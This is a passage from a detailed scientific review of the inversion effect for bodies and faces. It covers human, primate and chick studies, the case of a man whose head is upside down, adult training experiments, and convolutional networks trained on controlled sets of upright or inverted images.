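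In a second experiment, participants kept their eyes on a dot, and the researchers positioned each figure so that its head, torso or pelvis fell on the dot. Looking at or near the head improved performance, so people's usual gaze habits cause part of the inversion effect for whole bodies. But the effect remained for both whole and headless figures when people looked at the same body part in both orientations, so orientation itself appeared to matter more than gaze.

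This method cannot fully equalise what the eye receives from upright and inverted bodies. When a viewer looks at the head, the rest of the body lies below the point of gaze if it is upright and above it if it is inverted. The researchers also excluded six volunteers who could not keep their eyes still enough, so the participants were a selected group. Even so, gaze is unlikely to explain the whole effect. *Configural processing in body posture recognition* reports that inversion reliably affected the length of people's first fixation but not their second, so the difficulty seems to begin early in viewing.

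### The arrangement of parts and of people

If people recognise postures by the arrangement of the parts, inversion should matter less when the parts appear alone or in the wrong places. Reed, Stone and colleagues (2006), in *Turning Configural Processing Upside Down*, compared whole bodies with isolated parts, scrambled bodies and half-bodies. They concluded that people use the body's structural hierarchy, meaning which parts attach to which, rather than matching the figure against a complete template. Arizpe's team cite a supporting experiment in which inversion still impaired recognition of figures that had no head or trunk but had limbs in the usual positions.

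The effect of inversion can also depend on how two people are arranged. *The Two-Body Inversion Effect* reports that people recognised pairs of bodies more accurately when the bodies faced each other than when they faced apart. Inversion strongly impaired recognition of the facing pairs but not of the others. The proposed explanation is that the visual system groups two people who seem to be interacting, much as it groups a glass with a pitcher tilted towards it. Inversion would disrupt this grouping, which does not occur when people face apart. *Putting people in context* (Nudnou, Post and colleagues, 2023) reports that other researchers have replicated the effect, including with bodies that had no visible faces.

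Attention might also explain the advantage for facing pairs. A body tends to draw a viewer's attention in the direction it faces, so each member of a facing pair directs attention to the other. Earlier findings suggested that inversion greatly weakens this cueing. Vestner, Gray and Cook doubt that this dependence on orientation is specific to social cues (*Sensitivity to orientation is not unique to social attention cueing*, 2022). If attention produces the advantage, the two-body effect need not show that the visual system represents an interaction.

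### Monkeys matching human postures

Matsuno and Fujita (2018), in *Body inversion effect in monkeys*, showed pictures of standing people to four capuchin monkeys, which normally walk on four legs. A monkey saw one posture and then touched the matching one of two postures, so guessing would give 50%. The monkeys practised for an average of 43 sessions of 72 trials, about half of them with inverted figures. They then scored 89.8% on upright postures and 70.6% on inverted ones.

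The researchers then used new, harder postures and three altered versions of them. One version replaced the body parts with boxes and cylinders. Another showed only the arm or leg that distinguished the two postures. The third swapped the positions of the head and the other limbs around the torso. Twenty-two students did similar tests but saw the first picture for only half a second, so their scores are not directly comparable with the monkeys'.

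| Pictures | Monkeys, upright | Monkeys, inverted | People, upright | People, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole bodies | 69.5% | 59.6% | 85.7% | 80.3% |
| Boxes and cylinders | 64.3% | 63.4% | 84.6% | 81.5% |
| Single limbs | 72.5% | 72.1% | 94.0% | 97.7% |
| Scrambled bodies | 60.7% | 59.0% | 84.8% | 83.0% |

Only whole bodies produced an inversion effect in the monkeys. The single limbs are the best control, because the monkeys scored well above chance on them and inversion still made no difference. The scrambled bodies are a weaker control, because the monkeys were not far above chance on them even when they were upright. People also responded more slowly to inverted box-and-cylinder figures, perhaps because the figures were easy to see as human.

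Practice with both orientations did not remove the capuchins' inversion effect, as was also true of Jeon's marmosets. Matsuno and Fujita think that seeing upright human carers every day may explain why the capuchins processed human postures as people do.

The capuchins' results also bear on the idea that people recognise a posture by relating it to their own bodies, since an animal that walks on four legs can evidently show the inversion effect for a two-legged posture. Bosbach, Knoblich and colleagues (2007), in *Body Inversion Effect Without Body Sense*, tested a man who had lost his sense of touch and of his body's position. He still showed an inversion effect for postures and faces, but not for houses. The effect therefore doesn't require current sensations from the body, though bodily experience may still contribute. Reed, Nyberg and Grubb (2012), in *Contributions of Visual and Embodied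 Expertise to Body Perception*, compared human and dog postures. Accuracy fitted an explanation based on bodily experience, while response times fitted one based on visual experience.

### Chimpanzees and people who know them well

In *Body perception in chimpanzees and humans* (Gao, Kawakami and Tomonaga, 2020), seven chimpanzees matched pictures of human bodies. Although chimpanzees in research centres also see people every day, these seven did not show the usual slowing when whole bodies were inverted. They averaged 1,254 milliseconds with upright bodies and 1,170 with inverted ones. They were slower with inverted bodies only when the heads were missing.

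Gao's team suggest that human faces may have distracted or intimidated the chimpanzees. But the headless result was the only positive one in ten comparisons (five kinds of picture, each scored for speed and accuracy), so it could be due to chance. In an earlier study by the same group, chimpanzees did show an inversion effect for chimpanzee bodies, which disappeared when the researchers blurred the faces.

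The researchers also showed chimpanzee bodies to nine people with long experience of chimpanzees and 20 people without it. Inversion slowed the two groups by almost the same amount, from 980 to 1,067 milliseconds for the experts and from 916 to 1,006 milliseconds for the novices. Gao and colleagues describe the experts' slowing as an effect of expertise, but the comparison does not show that experience with chimpanzees increases the inversion effect, because its size did not differ significantly between the groups for any kind of picture. Both groups answered more than 93% of trials correctly in every condition, which may have hidden a difference in accuracy. The novices may also have applied what they knew about dogs, cats and other four-legged animals.

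### Recordings from macaque temporal cortex

In earlier recordings from monkeys, some neurons responded more strongly to upright bodies than to inverted ones. But the researchers had used upright bodies to search for neurons, which made them more likely to select ones with this preference. Zafirova and Vogels (2025), in *Integration of head and body orientations in the macaque superior temporal sulcus*, avoided this bias. They recorded from two macaques, in a groove of the temporal lobe where many neurons respond to faces and bodies. They included a unit (a single neuron or a small cluster) if it responded to a head, a headless body or a whole monkey, either upright or inverted. They then found the view that produced the unit's strongest response, again counting upright and inverted pictures equally.

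The pictures showed a computer-generated monkey, sitting or standing, rotated in depth to eight angles. The researchers flipped the pictures vertically to make the inverted versions. The macaques kept their eyes on a dot, and the pictured monkey's head was close to the dot in both orientations, so free eye movements could not have produced the result.

Upright whole monkeys produced stronger average responses than inverted ones in both poses, both recording regions and both animals. The difference was less consistent for heads alone and headless bodies. For heads, it was reliable in both animals only for the standing pose in the middle region of the groove.

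The neurons' responses also contained less information about inverted bodies. Zafirova and Vogels trained a simple classifier to use the responses of 60 units to identify which of the eight views a macaque was seeing. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. In the region nearer the front of the brain, the classifier was right 89% of the time for upright monkeys in both poses, but 82% for inverted sitting monkeys and 71% for inverted standing ones. It was also less accurate at identifying the angle between an inverted monkey's head and body. These recordings do not show whether the macaques would have found the inverted views harder to tell apart, because their only task was to keep looking at the dot.

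Zafirova and Vogels consider greater exposure to upright bodies during development the likely cause, but say this remains to be proved. They did not control what the macaques saw while growing up. One of their results also complicates the explanation, because it shows that unfamiliarity alone does not always weaken the response. The neurons responded about as strongly to pictures of a head turned directly backwards on its body, which the macaques had never seen in life, as to possible arrangements. The researchers suggest that inversion puts both the head and the body in an unusual orientation, whereas an impossible arrangement may do this to only one of them.

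### Size and reliability compared with faces

In the original experiments by Reed's team, inversion had about as large an effect for bodies as for faces, but later estimates vary widely. Axelsson and colleagues compare studies by Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Yovel's team had found a d of 4.5 for whole figures whose heads changed position. In the experiment with photographs, where the heads did not change, d was 0.60 for bodies seen from the front and 0.46 for bodies seen from behind. The studies differed in the number of participants, the pictures and the clues the head provided, so neither gives a general size for the effect.

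The choice of photographs can change the conclusion of an inversion study. Earlier researchers found a smaller inversion effect for sexualised pictures of women than for those of men, and inferred that viewers process the women more like objects. *Measuring objectification through the Body Inversion Paradigm* reports that this difference disappeared with a new set of pictures, and that inversion had a larger effect on less symmetrical pictures. Comparisons of two kinds of body therefore need pictures with similar postures and symmetry.

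None of these experiments tested neural networks for comparison. Tests of how well networks locate the joints of rotated people do not fill this gap, because they do not measure whether a network can tell two postures apart. Giving a network the original trials would not work either. When the correct answer is "same", the two pictures are identical, so a network without random noise would produce identical embeddings and could match them perfectly in either orientation. A useful test would vary the lighting, size or clothing between the two pictures, so that only the posture stayed the same. It would also need networks trained on known proportions of upright and inverted bodies, with faces and houses as comparisons.

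## What viewing history does to the human inversion effect

Almost everyone has seen mainly upright faces since birth, as their ancestors did. An adult's difficulty with inverted faces could therefore come from practice with upright ones, an inherited readiness for them, or both. Researchers can choose which orientations a neural network learns from, but they cannot raise a child among inverted faces, so they have had to rely on rare cases, including a man whose head is upside down.

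### Claudio

Claudio, a Brazilian accountant, was born with a disorder that fixed many of his joints in place. His head is bent back almost 180 degrees, so the back of it rests between his shoulder blades and his face is upside down relative to his torso. He usually kneels when he talks to people or watches television, so the faces he sees are upside down relative to his own. His mother recalls holding him as a baby in positions that had the same result. He has occasionally lain on his front with his head tilted up, which gives his face the same orientation as other people's.

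Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023), in *The development of upright face perception depends on evolved orientation-specific mechanisms*, tested Claudio at home when he was 42. They call a face upright if its eyes are above its mouth in the room, regardless of the viewer's orientation. So when Claudio kneels, an upright face has the same orientation on his retina as an inverted face has on other people's.

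Claudio should do better with upright faces if only experience matters, because he has seen far more of them, and better with inverted faces if only an evolved mechanism matters, because they match the orientation of his own face. If both matter, his results should fall in between, and he might do about equally well with each.

In seven detection tasks, he had to find a face in blotchy two-tone pictures. In seven identity tasks, he had to match faces across different viewpoints. He also did another task twice, picking the Thatcher face out of three faces. Twenty-two people of about his age did the same tasks online.

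| Task | Chance | Controls, upright | Controls, inverted | Claudio, upright | Claudio, inverted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a face | 43% | 89.5% | 57.6% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| Matching identity | 36% | 82.5% | 63.6% | 61.0% | 67.5% |
| Finding the Thatcher face | 33% | 95.8% | 51.0% | 91.5% | 75.0% |

Every control showed an inversion effect of at least 21 points in detection and 10 points in identity matching. Claudio's effects were close to zero in detection and slightly negative in identity matching, both significantly smaller than the controls'. He scored well above chance throughout, so floor effects do not explain his small inversion effects. Duchaine and his co-authors treat his upright and inverted scores as similar in both kinds of task. He did better with upright faces on some individual tests and with inverted faces on others, but in detection, where the team checked,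 this variation was no larger than a typical control's. Earlier tests in 2015 also gave nearly equal averages for upright and inverted faces.

The team concludes that experience and evolved mechanisms both contribute to the normal inversion effect. The evidence for experience is clearest in detection, where Claudio found upright faces more accurately than any control found inverted ones, although both were upside down for the viewer. He showed no such benefit in identity matching, where he scored 61.0%, about the same as the controls' 63.6%. Hagen, Laguesse and Rossion (2024), in *Extensive Visual Training in Adulthood Reduces an Implicit Neural Marker*, take this as a sign that a lifetime of experience could not overcome a biological constraint present from birth.

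That interpretation depends on Claudio's face recognition being otherwise typical, which is doubtful. He scored 45.8% on a standard test of memory for upright faces, against an average of 84.0% for people in the United States. He named 19 of 56 famous faces, while his sister named 26 and a neighbour 36, though all three reported similar exposure to the celebrities. Duchaine and colleagues raise the possibility that an inherited face system deteriorated because it seldom received faces in the orientation it needed, and that Claudio now recognises faces by other means. If so, his scores would be weak evidence about how the usual system develops.

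His viewing history is also uncertain, because nobody recorded it. If he had seen both orientations equally often, experience alone could explain his equal scores. The researchers answer that he was much better at spotting upright Thatcher faces than inverted ones, and that only greater exposure to upright faces could have caused this. The argument is reasonable but rests on a single type of task. They suggest that this task depends more on experience because human ancestors did not need to do it, whereas they did need to find and recognise faces. The difference between his results on this task and on detection was statistically significant, but the difference between this task and identity matching was not.

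Claudio's case alone is enough to show that an adult can see faces every day for decades and still not develop the usual inversion effect in detection or identity matching. It cannot show how much of the effect in other people comes from experience and how much from inheritance. If both contribute, the predicted result could fall anywhere between the two extremes, so almost any moderate result would have fitted. Equal scores for upright and inverted faces do not mean that the two contribute equally.

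### What newborns prefer and what they see

Newborn babies look longer at three dark blobs arranged like two eyes above a mouth than at the same pattern upside down. The inverted pattern is a good control because it has the same brightness and amount of detail. According to the review *Face detection mechanisms*, researchers have reported the preference within minutes of birth, and similar preferences in newly hatched chicks and tortoises that had never seen a face.

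In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) looked for neurons that might produce the preference. They kept chicks for a week in cages without reflective surfaces, and the experimenter wore a black mask. Of 540 neurons, 43 responded differently to the upright pattern than to all the alternatives, including an inverted pattern and single features. About 20 would be expected by chance. The chicks' brains therefore had some selectivity for upright faces without the chicks having seen any, but the contrast with other patterns was modest, since 33 neurons were selective for the inverted pattern.

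Brain imaging of monkeys supports the opposite conclusion. In monkeys raised without seeing faces, the areas that normally specialise in faces were missing or underdeveloped. Kobylkov's team argue that months of deprivation may have damaged a system present at birth, and Duchaine's team suggest something similar may have happened to Claudio. On this view, an animal needs to see faces to keep the system working, even if it was born with it.

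The human evidence has gaps too. *The domestic chick as an animal model of autism spectrum disorder* describes a report that fetuses in the last three months of pregnancy turned their heads towards upright face-like patterns. A follow-up study confirmed that fetuses preferred face-like patterns, but did not find that they preferred them upright. *Development of Attention to Faces during the First 3 Years* reports that in most studies the preference for faces disappears between one and three months of age and returns after about three and a half months. Babies of that age are difficult to test, so some of these studies may have missed a preference.

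Most inversion experiments measure the ability to tell two people apart, which is different from looking longer at a face-like pattern. A few studies found that newborns recognised upright faces somewhat better than inverted ones, according to *Face Orientation and Motion Differently Affect the Deployment of Visual Attention*, but most of the evidence comes from infants older than four months.

By then, infants have had a great deal of practice with faces. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study in which parents put a head-mounted camera on their baby during waking hours over two weeks. The researchers collected nearly 20 hours of video from one-month-olds and more than 25 hours from three-month-olds. Faces were in view for a quarter of the time. The younger babies were awake for about seven hours a day and the older ones for about nine, so faces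 were in view for roughly two hours a day, which adds up to more than 200 hours by four months.

Sugden and Moulson, whose work Duchaine's team cite, found that most of those faces are the same way up as the baby's own at one and three months, though faces at other angles gave the babies the best views. *Non-Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime* (Nikolov, 2026) summarises similar recordings, in which young infants see many upright faces close up and the share of faces in view then falls, most steeply in the first four months. An inversion effect at four months, though early, is therefore not evidence of a mechanism that works without experience.

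Babies born with dense cataracts in both eyes miss this early period because they receive no useful visual input until surgeons remove the cataracts, which in these studies happened between 2 and 18 months of age. Hagen and colleagues report that such people still have difficulty recognising faces as adults, and do almost as badly with upright faces as with inverted ones. Early vision therefore seems necessary for normal skill with upright faces. But cataracts deprive a baby of all detailed vision, so these cases cannot show what would happen to a child who saw plenty of faces in the wrong orientation.

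### Growth through childhood

If practice with upright faces produces the inversion effect, the effect should grow as children get older. The evidence is mixed, partly because older children also have better memory and attention.

De Heering, Rossion and Maurer (2012), in *Developmental changes in face recognition during childhood*, gave a face-matching test to children aged 6 to 12 and to adults. The children's accuracy improved with age, significantly more for upright faces than for inverted ones. Ewing, Mares and colleagues (2023), in *Orientation effects support specialist processing of upright unfamiliar faces*, asked 132 children aged 6 to 11 and 37 adults to match different pictures of the same unfamiliar people. Even the six-year-olds did better with upright faces, but this advantage did not grow steadily through childhood. It was larger in adults, but not significantly.

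Electrical recordings from the scalp avoid some of these problems because children do not have to remember faces or choose an answer. *The right hemispheric dominance for face perception in preschool children* measured the brain's response to differences between individual faces. In preschoolers, this response was only 11% larger for upright faces than for inverted ones. In earlier studies, the response to upright faces was about twice the response to inverted faces at ages 8 to 12, and almost two and a half times in adults.

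The response to upright faces was nearly the same size in preschoolers (0.878 microvolts) as in adults (0.885), so the inversion effect seems to grow with age because the response to inverted faces weakens. A visual system that specialises in the faces it sees might well develop this way. However, the comparison combines different studies, and the brain matures during the same years that children gain experience, so either maturation or experience could explain a gradual increase.

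### Training adults on inverted faces

Training experiments with adults can separate the effects of experience from those of age. In early attempts, people mostly got better at the particular faces they had practised. Hussain, Sekuler and Bennett, in *Perceptual learning modifies inversion effects for faces and textures*, trained one group to identify upright faces and another to identify inverted ones. The inversion effect grew after upright training and shrank after inverted training, but the gains were highly specific to the trained faces. Pachai, Bennett and Sekuler gave people three practice sessions with inverted faces and also found no reliable benefit for new ones. Participants may simply learn to spot a mark or an eyebrow that identifies each picture.

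Renaud Laguesse and his co-workers used longer and more varied training, in which eight adults spent 16 hours over two weeks learning to recognise 30 inverted faces (*Reduction of the Face Inversion Effect in Adulthood Following Training*, 2013). Afterwards, their inversion effect for faces they had never seen before was 40% smaller.

Hagen, Laguesse and Rossion repeated the training with 28 adults and analysed data from 26 of them. The participants trained for about two hours a day on eight days. They learned names for the 30 inverted faces, each photographed from the front and from 30 degrees to either side, and repeated the naming task until they made no mistakes. They also practised telling the learned faces from new ones and matching inverted faces across viewpoints.

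Before and after the training, participants saw a new face for 400 milliseconds and then tried to pick the same person, shown from a different viewpoint, out of four faces. Guessing would give 25% accuracy. Accuracy for inverted faces rose from 70.0% to 81.0%, while accuracy for upright faces barely changed, from 86.7% to 88.3%. The inversion effect therefore fell by 56%, from 16.7 points to 7.3.

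People might have improved at the task without seeing inverted faces any better, for example by learning which strategy to use. To check this, the researchers recorded electrical brain activity from the scalp during a task that did not involve recognising anyone. Participants watched for colour changes in a small cross while faces appeared at a rate of almost six a second. The same face was repeated, except that every fifth face was a different person's. If the brain distinguishes the people, its electrical activity contains a rhythm at the rate of the identity changes, about 1.2 times a second.

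Before training, this rhythm was twice as strong for upright faces (1.14 microvolts) as for inverted ones (0.57). Afterwards it was 1.11 for upright faces and 0.86 for inverted ones, again a 56% reduction in the difference. The general response to the flashing pictures did not change in this way. People whose brain responses changed more also tended to improve more in the matching task (r = 0.46), although with 26 people the true correlation could be anywhere from weak to strong.

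These results are strong evidence that experience can change the inversion effect even in adults. An untrained group would make the evidence stronger by showing how much taking the test twice improves scores on inverted faces. The tests before and after training used different faces, but scores for upright faces barely changed, which suggests that the later set was not much easier. The final test took place one day after training ended, so how long the benefit lasts is unknown.

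Sixteen hours of training helped these adults more than decades of exposure helped Claudio's identity matching. The participants in the training study already recognised upright faces well, and may have adapted that skill to inverted ones. They also received constant feedback on who was who. Claudio never had a normal supply of faces in the orientation that matched his own, so he may have had no such skill to adapt. The 7-point effect that remained after training need not be inherited, because 16 hours is very little compared with more than twenty years of seeing upright faces.

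Short exposure can also bring out an inversion effect that was barely evident before. People see hands, especially their own, at many angles. In *Inversion Effect of Hand Postures*, Tao, Xu and colleagues (2022) found no difference in response times between upright and inverted hands early in their experiment, but a difference appeared after several blocks of trials, even though both orientations were equally common. They suggest that repetition gave people access to what they had learned about upright hands over a lifetime. In a later experiment, brief training on one orientation produced an advantage for that orientation. However, the evidence that the effect was absent at first comes only from response times. People made fewer errors with upright hands overall (3.6% against 5.1%), and this difference did not change reliably during the session.

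### Upright relative to the eyes, the body or the ground

When someone sits at a desk, an upright face is aligned with their eyes, their body, the room and gravity. These frames of reference line up in most experiments, so a participant's viewing history could have tuned their vision to any of them. When a person lies on one side, a face that is upright in the room is turned 90 degrees on the retina.

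Troje (2003), in *Reference Frames for Orientation Anisotropies in Face Recognition and Biological-Motion Perception*, rotated the observers as well as the pictures, and found that face recognition depended only on the face's orientation relative to the observer. Davidenko and Flusberg (2012), in *Environmental inversion effects in face perception*, suspected that this large effect had hidden a smaller effect of the face's orientation relative to the room. They had people lie on their sides with their heads strapped in place, and showed them faces that were upright or inverted relative to either the viewer or the room. In this position, upright and inverted faces defined relative to the viewer were equally far from upright relative to the room, and vice versa.

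Fifty people judged the expressions of two-tone faces. They were right 94% of the time when the face was upright relative to their heads and 70% when it was inverted. For faces turned sideways on the retina, they scored 84.3% if the face was upright in the room and 79.6% if it was upside down. A memory test with 25 other people gave the same pattern. The eyes roll slightly when the head tilts, by about 4 degrees on average in these participants, which could have favoured faces upright in the room. The researchers repeated the experiment with the headrest adjusted for each person's eye roll, and the small advantage remained.

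This effect could come from gravity or from the visible room, because the walls, desk and screen were all aligned with gravity. In a rotating-room experiment, the environment had no reliable effect on face perception, only a trend in the same direction. In a microgravity experiment, the inversion effect relative to the viewer was the same size with and without gravitational cues. Davidenko and Flusberg suggest that people learn the environmental frame from experience, since faces usually stay upright in the room when the viewer's head tilts.

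The visual system can take gravity into account. *Object representation in a gravitational reference frame* describes a monkey neuron that responded most strongly to objects at a particular angle. When the researchers tilted the monkey 25 degrees to either side, the neuron still responded most strongly to the same angle relative to the ground, although the image on the retina had turned.

When Claudio kneels, an upright face is aligned with gravity and his torso but not with his eyes. If gravity or the torso strongly influenced face perception, it could have improved his scores for upright faces without any contribution from practice. This is unlikely to explain most of his results because the environmental effect is small in other people, but Duchaine's team tested him only while he was kneeling.

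The face itself also provides a frame of reference. People identify faces mainly from horizontal structure, such as the lines of the eyes, eyebrows and mouth. In *Dissociating retina- and face-centered reference frames of human face recognition*, Dumont and Goffaux filtered pictures of famous actors so that each contained structure in only a narrow range of directions, then showed them to 42 adults upright or turned by 45 or 90 degrees. Recognition was always best with the structure that ran across the face, even when a 90-degree turn had made it vertical on the retina. Rotation still made the faces harder to recognise, and a 90-degree turn reduced the advantage of this structure. People therefore look for the same information in a tilted face, but use it less well as the face turns away from its usual orientation on the retina.

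A network that receives still images has only the image frame as a reference for orientation. It has no body or sense of gravity, and rotating the whole picture also rotates any floor or wall in it. When people tilt their heads and see a rotated face, signals from the inner ear and neck account for the rotation. A network trained on rotated photographs lacks those signals, so even with the same mix of angles, its experience would not fully match a person's.

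## Networks trained on controlled sets of images

Claudio's results are hard to interpret partly because nobody recorded what he saw. A neural network has no visual experience before training, and the researcher chooses every training image, its orientation, and the task the network learns. The researcher can change only one of these choices, train a second network, and test both on the same pictures.

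### Turning the training faces upside down

When Dobs and colleagues trained networks only on inverted faces, the inversion effect reversed, and the networks did better on inverted faces than on upright ones. The upright advantage in ordinary face networks therefore comes from their training images. If upright photographs were easier for any network to tell apart, the advantage would have remained.

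The design of many networks almost guarantees that training on inverted faces instead of upright ones will reverse the inversion effect. VGG-16, for example, is a widely used convolutional network with 16 layers of weights. If all the filters in a trained VGG-16 are turned upside down and the later connections are rearranged to match, the network responds to an inverted face exactly as the original did to the same face upright. Likewise, if the filters start upside down and the training images are upside down too, each adjustment to the weights during training is an upside-down copy of the original adjustment. Any set of random starting weights is as likely as its upside-down copy, so a network trained from random weights on inverted faces should show, on average, as large an inversion effect as one trained on upright faces, but in the opposite direction.

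The reversal is a good check that nothing else in the experiment favoured upright faces. It does not predict what a brain would do, because a brain may not start out neutral between the two orientations, as Claudio's nearly equal scores for them suggest.

The task also matters, since the networks that Dobs and her co-authors trained to name objects and detect faces lacked the human-like inversion effect. To detect faces, a network has to treat all faces alike, so it can discard the small differences between people's faces. Such a network may also identify upright faces so poorly that inversion can hardly lower its accuracy, and this floor effect would explain part of the result. Their car-trained network did show an inversion effect, which shows that learning fine distinctions within a category can produce the effect even when no faces are involved.

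### Learning kinds and learning individuals

Yovel, Grosbard and Abudraham (2023), in *Deep learning models challenge the prevailing assumption*, compared several categories while matching the amount of training. They first trained a VGG-16 network on 300 pictures of each of 500 kinds of inanimate object. They then retrained every layer of separate copies to name objects, name bird species, recognise individual people or recognise individual birds. Their collection contained only 30 individual birds, so each copy learned 30 classes from 100 pictures per class. In another comparison, without the individual birds, the networks learned 260 classes.

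The researchers tested whether each network's embeddings separated same-class pairs of new pictures from different-class pairs. Each network showed an inversion effect only for the kind of picture it had learned. The effect was much larger for faces and individual birds than for objects and bird species, which fits the results from human budgerigar experts.

Yovel and her co-authors explain the difference by how similar the classes are. Two people look more alike than a chair and a bicycle, so a network that identifies people has to rely on finer details, which it learns to recognize in only one orientation. They think this does not require Diamond and Carey's second-order relations, because the pictures of individual birds showed no clear shared layout of parts. They matched the number of pictures but not the range of orientations in them, so some of the difference between categories could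 come from how consistently the photographs showed each kind of thing the same way up.

During retraining, the team also rotated the pictures at random by up to 40 degrees in either direction, but the inversion effect remained. An inverted face is still 140 degrees from the nearest training orientation, so training on moderate tilts evidently does not remove the difficulty with inversion.

The experiment also undermines an assumption shared by psychologists on both sides of the dispute over expertise, that an inversion effect as large for birds or dogs as for faces would mean that experts process them with the same system. Separate networks produced similar effects for faces and individual birds. But this result does not show that the brain has separate systems, since the researchers had built the networks separately. Kanwisher, Gupta and Dobs (2023) give a different argument against a shared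 system in *CNNs reveal the computational implausibility of the expertise hypothesis*. They found that networks trained on general object categories were a better starting point for learning fine distinctions than networks trained on faces, so a brain that had to learn about birds would gain little by using its face system.

Yovel and colleagues report effect sizes that are very large by the standards of psychology but cannot be compared with those from human experiments. With 30 classes, Cohen's d was 7.34 for faces, 4.79 for individual birds, 2.93 for bird species and 1.84 for objects. In a human experiment, d usually compares the average effect with the variation between people, but here the variation is between 30 batches of image pairs, all shown to the same network. Each batch contained 50 same-class and 50 different-class pairs. With four times as many pairs per batch, the random variation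 between batches would roughly halve and d would roughly double, although the network would be no more sensitive to inversion. The values are also a poor guide to how inversion effects differ within the study, because the drop in AUC did not differ significantly between faces and individual birds even though d was much larger for faces.

### Varying the amount of face experience

Guy and colleagues asked how the inversion effect develops as a network sees more upright faces. They varied the number of people in the training set (2, 5, 10, 50, 100, 200, 500 and 1,000) and the number of photographs per person (1, 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 300), which gave 64 combinations. With few people, the result could depend on which ones were chosen, so the researchers trained 30 VGG-16 networks for each combination with up to 100 people. They trained one for each combination with more people, for a total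 of 1,224 networks.

The main test used 3,506 pairs of photographs of White people whom the networks had not seen in training, first upright and then inverted. Another set of about 80 pairs showed Asian people, whose faces were absent from the training sets. The researchers grouped the networks by their total number of training photographs.

| Training photographs | Networks | Drop in AUC, White faces | Drop in AUC, Asian faces |
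|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10 | 60 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10–99 | 240 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| 100–999 | 422 | 0.018 | 0.011 |
| 1,000–9,999 | 337 | 0.089 | 0.047 |
| 10,000–99,999 | 160 | 0.180 | 0.151 |

The inversion effect for White faces was small but clear with hundreds of photographs (0.018), and ten times as large with tens of thousands (0.18). The team left out the five networks with 100,000 photographs or more because there were so few, but including them gave similar results.

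Asian faces also produced a large inversion effect, although the networks had never learned to identify an Asian person. What a network learns about upright faces evidently carries over to upright faces of a new group. The effect was smaller than for White faces, perhaps partly because the two sets of test pictures came from different collections.

Inversion was only one of several changes that lowered these networks' performance. In the most experienced group, AUC was 0.175 lower for upright Asian faces than for upright White faces, and 0.191 lower for upright infant faces than for upright adult faces. These drops were about as large as the drop from turning a familiar kind of face upside down. This would be expected if the inversion effect is one example of a general weakness on images outside the range of the training set.

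The researchers also compared five mixtures of 10,000 photographs each, ranging from 50 people with 200 photographs each to 1,000 people with 10 each. They found no consistent trend, which suggests that more photographs of each person can make up for training on fewer people. The evidence is thin, because three of the five mixtures had only one network each. The results for highly experienced networks also come mainly from small sets of people. Of the 160 networks in the last row of the table, 150 were trained on only 50 or 100 people.

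Yovel's team, by contrast, had earlier concluded that the amount of experience did not matter, because they found the same pattern with 30, 260 and 1,000 classes. But the two experiments covered different ranges of experience. Yovel's smallest face set contained 3,000 photographs, and the network trained on it had already been trained on 150,000 pictures of objects. Guy's smallest sets contained two photographs, and her networks started from random weights. Yovel's team also tested new photographs of people the networks had learned to recognise, while Guy's team tested strangers. A network can become good at recognising 30 familiar people long before it can tell strangers apart. Even so, the effect in Guy's networks doubled between the last two rows of the table, so the claim that experience makes no difference is too strong.

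### Why the result does not settle the human case

A general-purpose network trained on enough upright faces becomes much less accurate when faces are inverted. Experience alone can therefore produce an inversion effect in a network, so the effect is not in itself evidence of an inherited face mechanism. Before such experiments, it was reasonable to suppose that only a specialised system would lose so much accuracy.

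But an effect can have more than one sufficient cause. *Visual Expertise Explains Image Inversion Effects* (2024) describes a network that imitates the mapping from the eye to the brain, and attributes part of the difficulty with inverted faces to that mapping. An inherited preference for upright faces could be another cause. All three causes might operate in people, and the network experiments cannot measure how much each contributes.

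*A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect* reports that a standard network performed nearly at chance on inverted faces, much worse than people do. The size of this effect is another reason for caution. If ordinary training makes a network this much worse than people, something in human vision or experience must prevent part of the loss.

The networks also learned differently from children. The procedure that adjusts their weights has no known counterpart in the brain, and a child, unlike the networks, can connect faces with voices. Guy and her co-authors compare how the inversion effect grows across their networks with how it grows in childhood. But each network learned separately from its own fixed set of pictures, so they are comparing separate learners that have different amounts of experience with a single child whose experience accumulates.

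They propose imitating development more closely when modelling the other-race effect, the tendency to recognise faces of one's own race better. Researchers could introduce faces of another race at different stages of training, then freeze some of the weights to imitate an adult's less changeable visual system. The same procedure with inverted faces would be a useful counterpart to the experiment in which adults practised on inverted faces for 16 hours.

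### Inversion effects without face training

Some studies report face inversion effects in networks trained only to recognise objects, which seems to contradict Dobs and colleagues. In *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024), Zhao, Chen and colleagues took five networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and retrained only the last layer of each to sort pictures into faces and objects. This procedure, called transfer learning, tests what a network can do with features it learned for another purpose. Inversion lowered the networks' scores on faces by 5 to 8 percentage points but did not lower those on objects.

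The difference in tasks explains much of the disagreement. Zhao's networks had to detect whether a picture contained a face, whereas Dobs and colleagues tested whether networks could tell faces apart. The objects were also a weak comparison, because an upside-down chair is still not a face and inverting it should rarely change a network's answer. Four of the five networks scored slightly higher on inverted objects than on upright ones.

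Zhao and colleagues argue that earlier researchers had tested object-trained networks on faces without first training them on any face task. Tian and colleagues had already run an experiment that avoids this objection. They took versions of AlexNet, an older eight-layer design, and VGG-16 that had previously learned either objects or faces, and retrained only the last layer to recognise 30 people and 30 individual cups from 75 upright pictures of each. The object-trained versions did worse on inverted pictures, but their loss was not significantly larger for faces than for cups. The face-trained versions lost significantly more on faces. Both designs gave the same pattern, so the earlier training mattered more than the design.

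Networks trained on objects can also learn to identify people. In a later experiment, Zhao and colleagues retrained the networks' last layer to recognise 1,000 people. The ImageNet networks averaged 34% correct, against 0.1% for guessing, so object features evidently contain a good deal of information about identity. They did not report an inversion test for this task, which would have been the most direct comparison with Tian's and Dobs's results.

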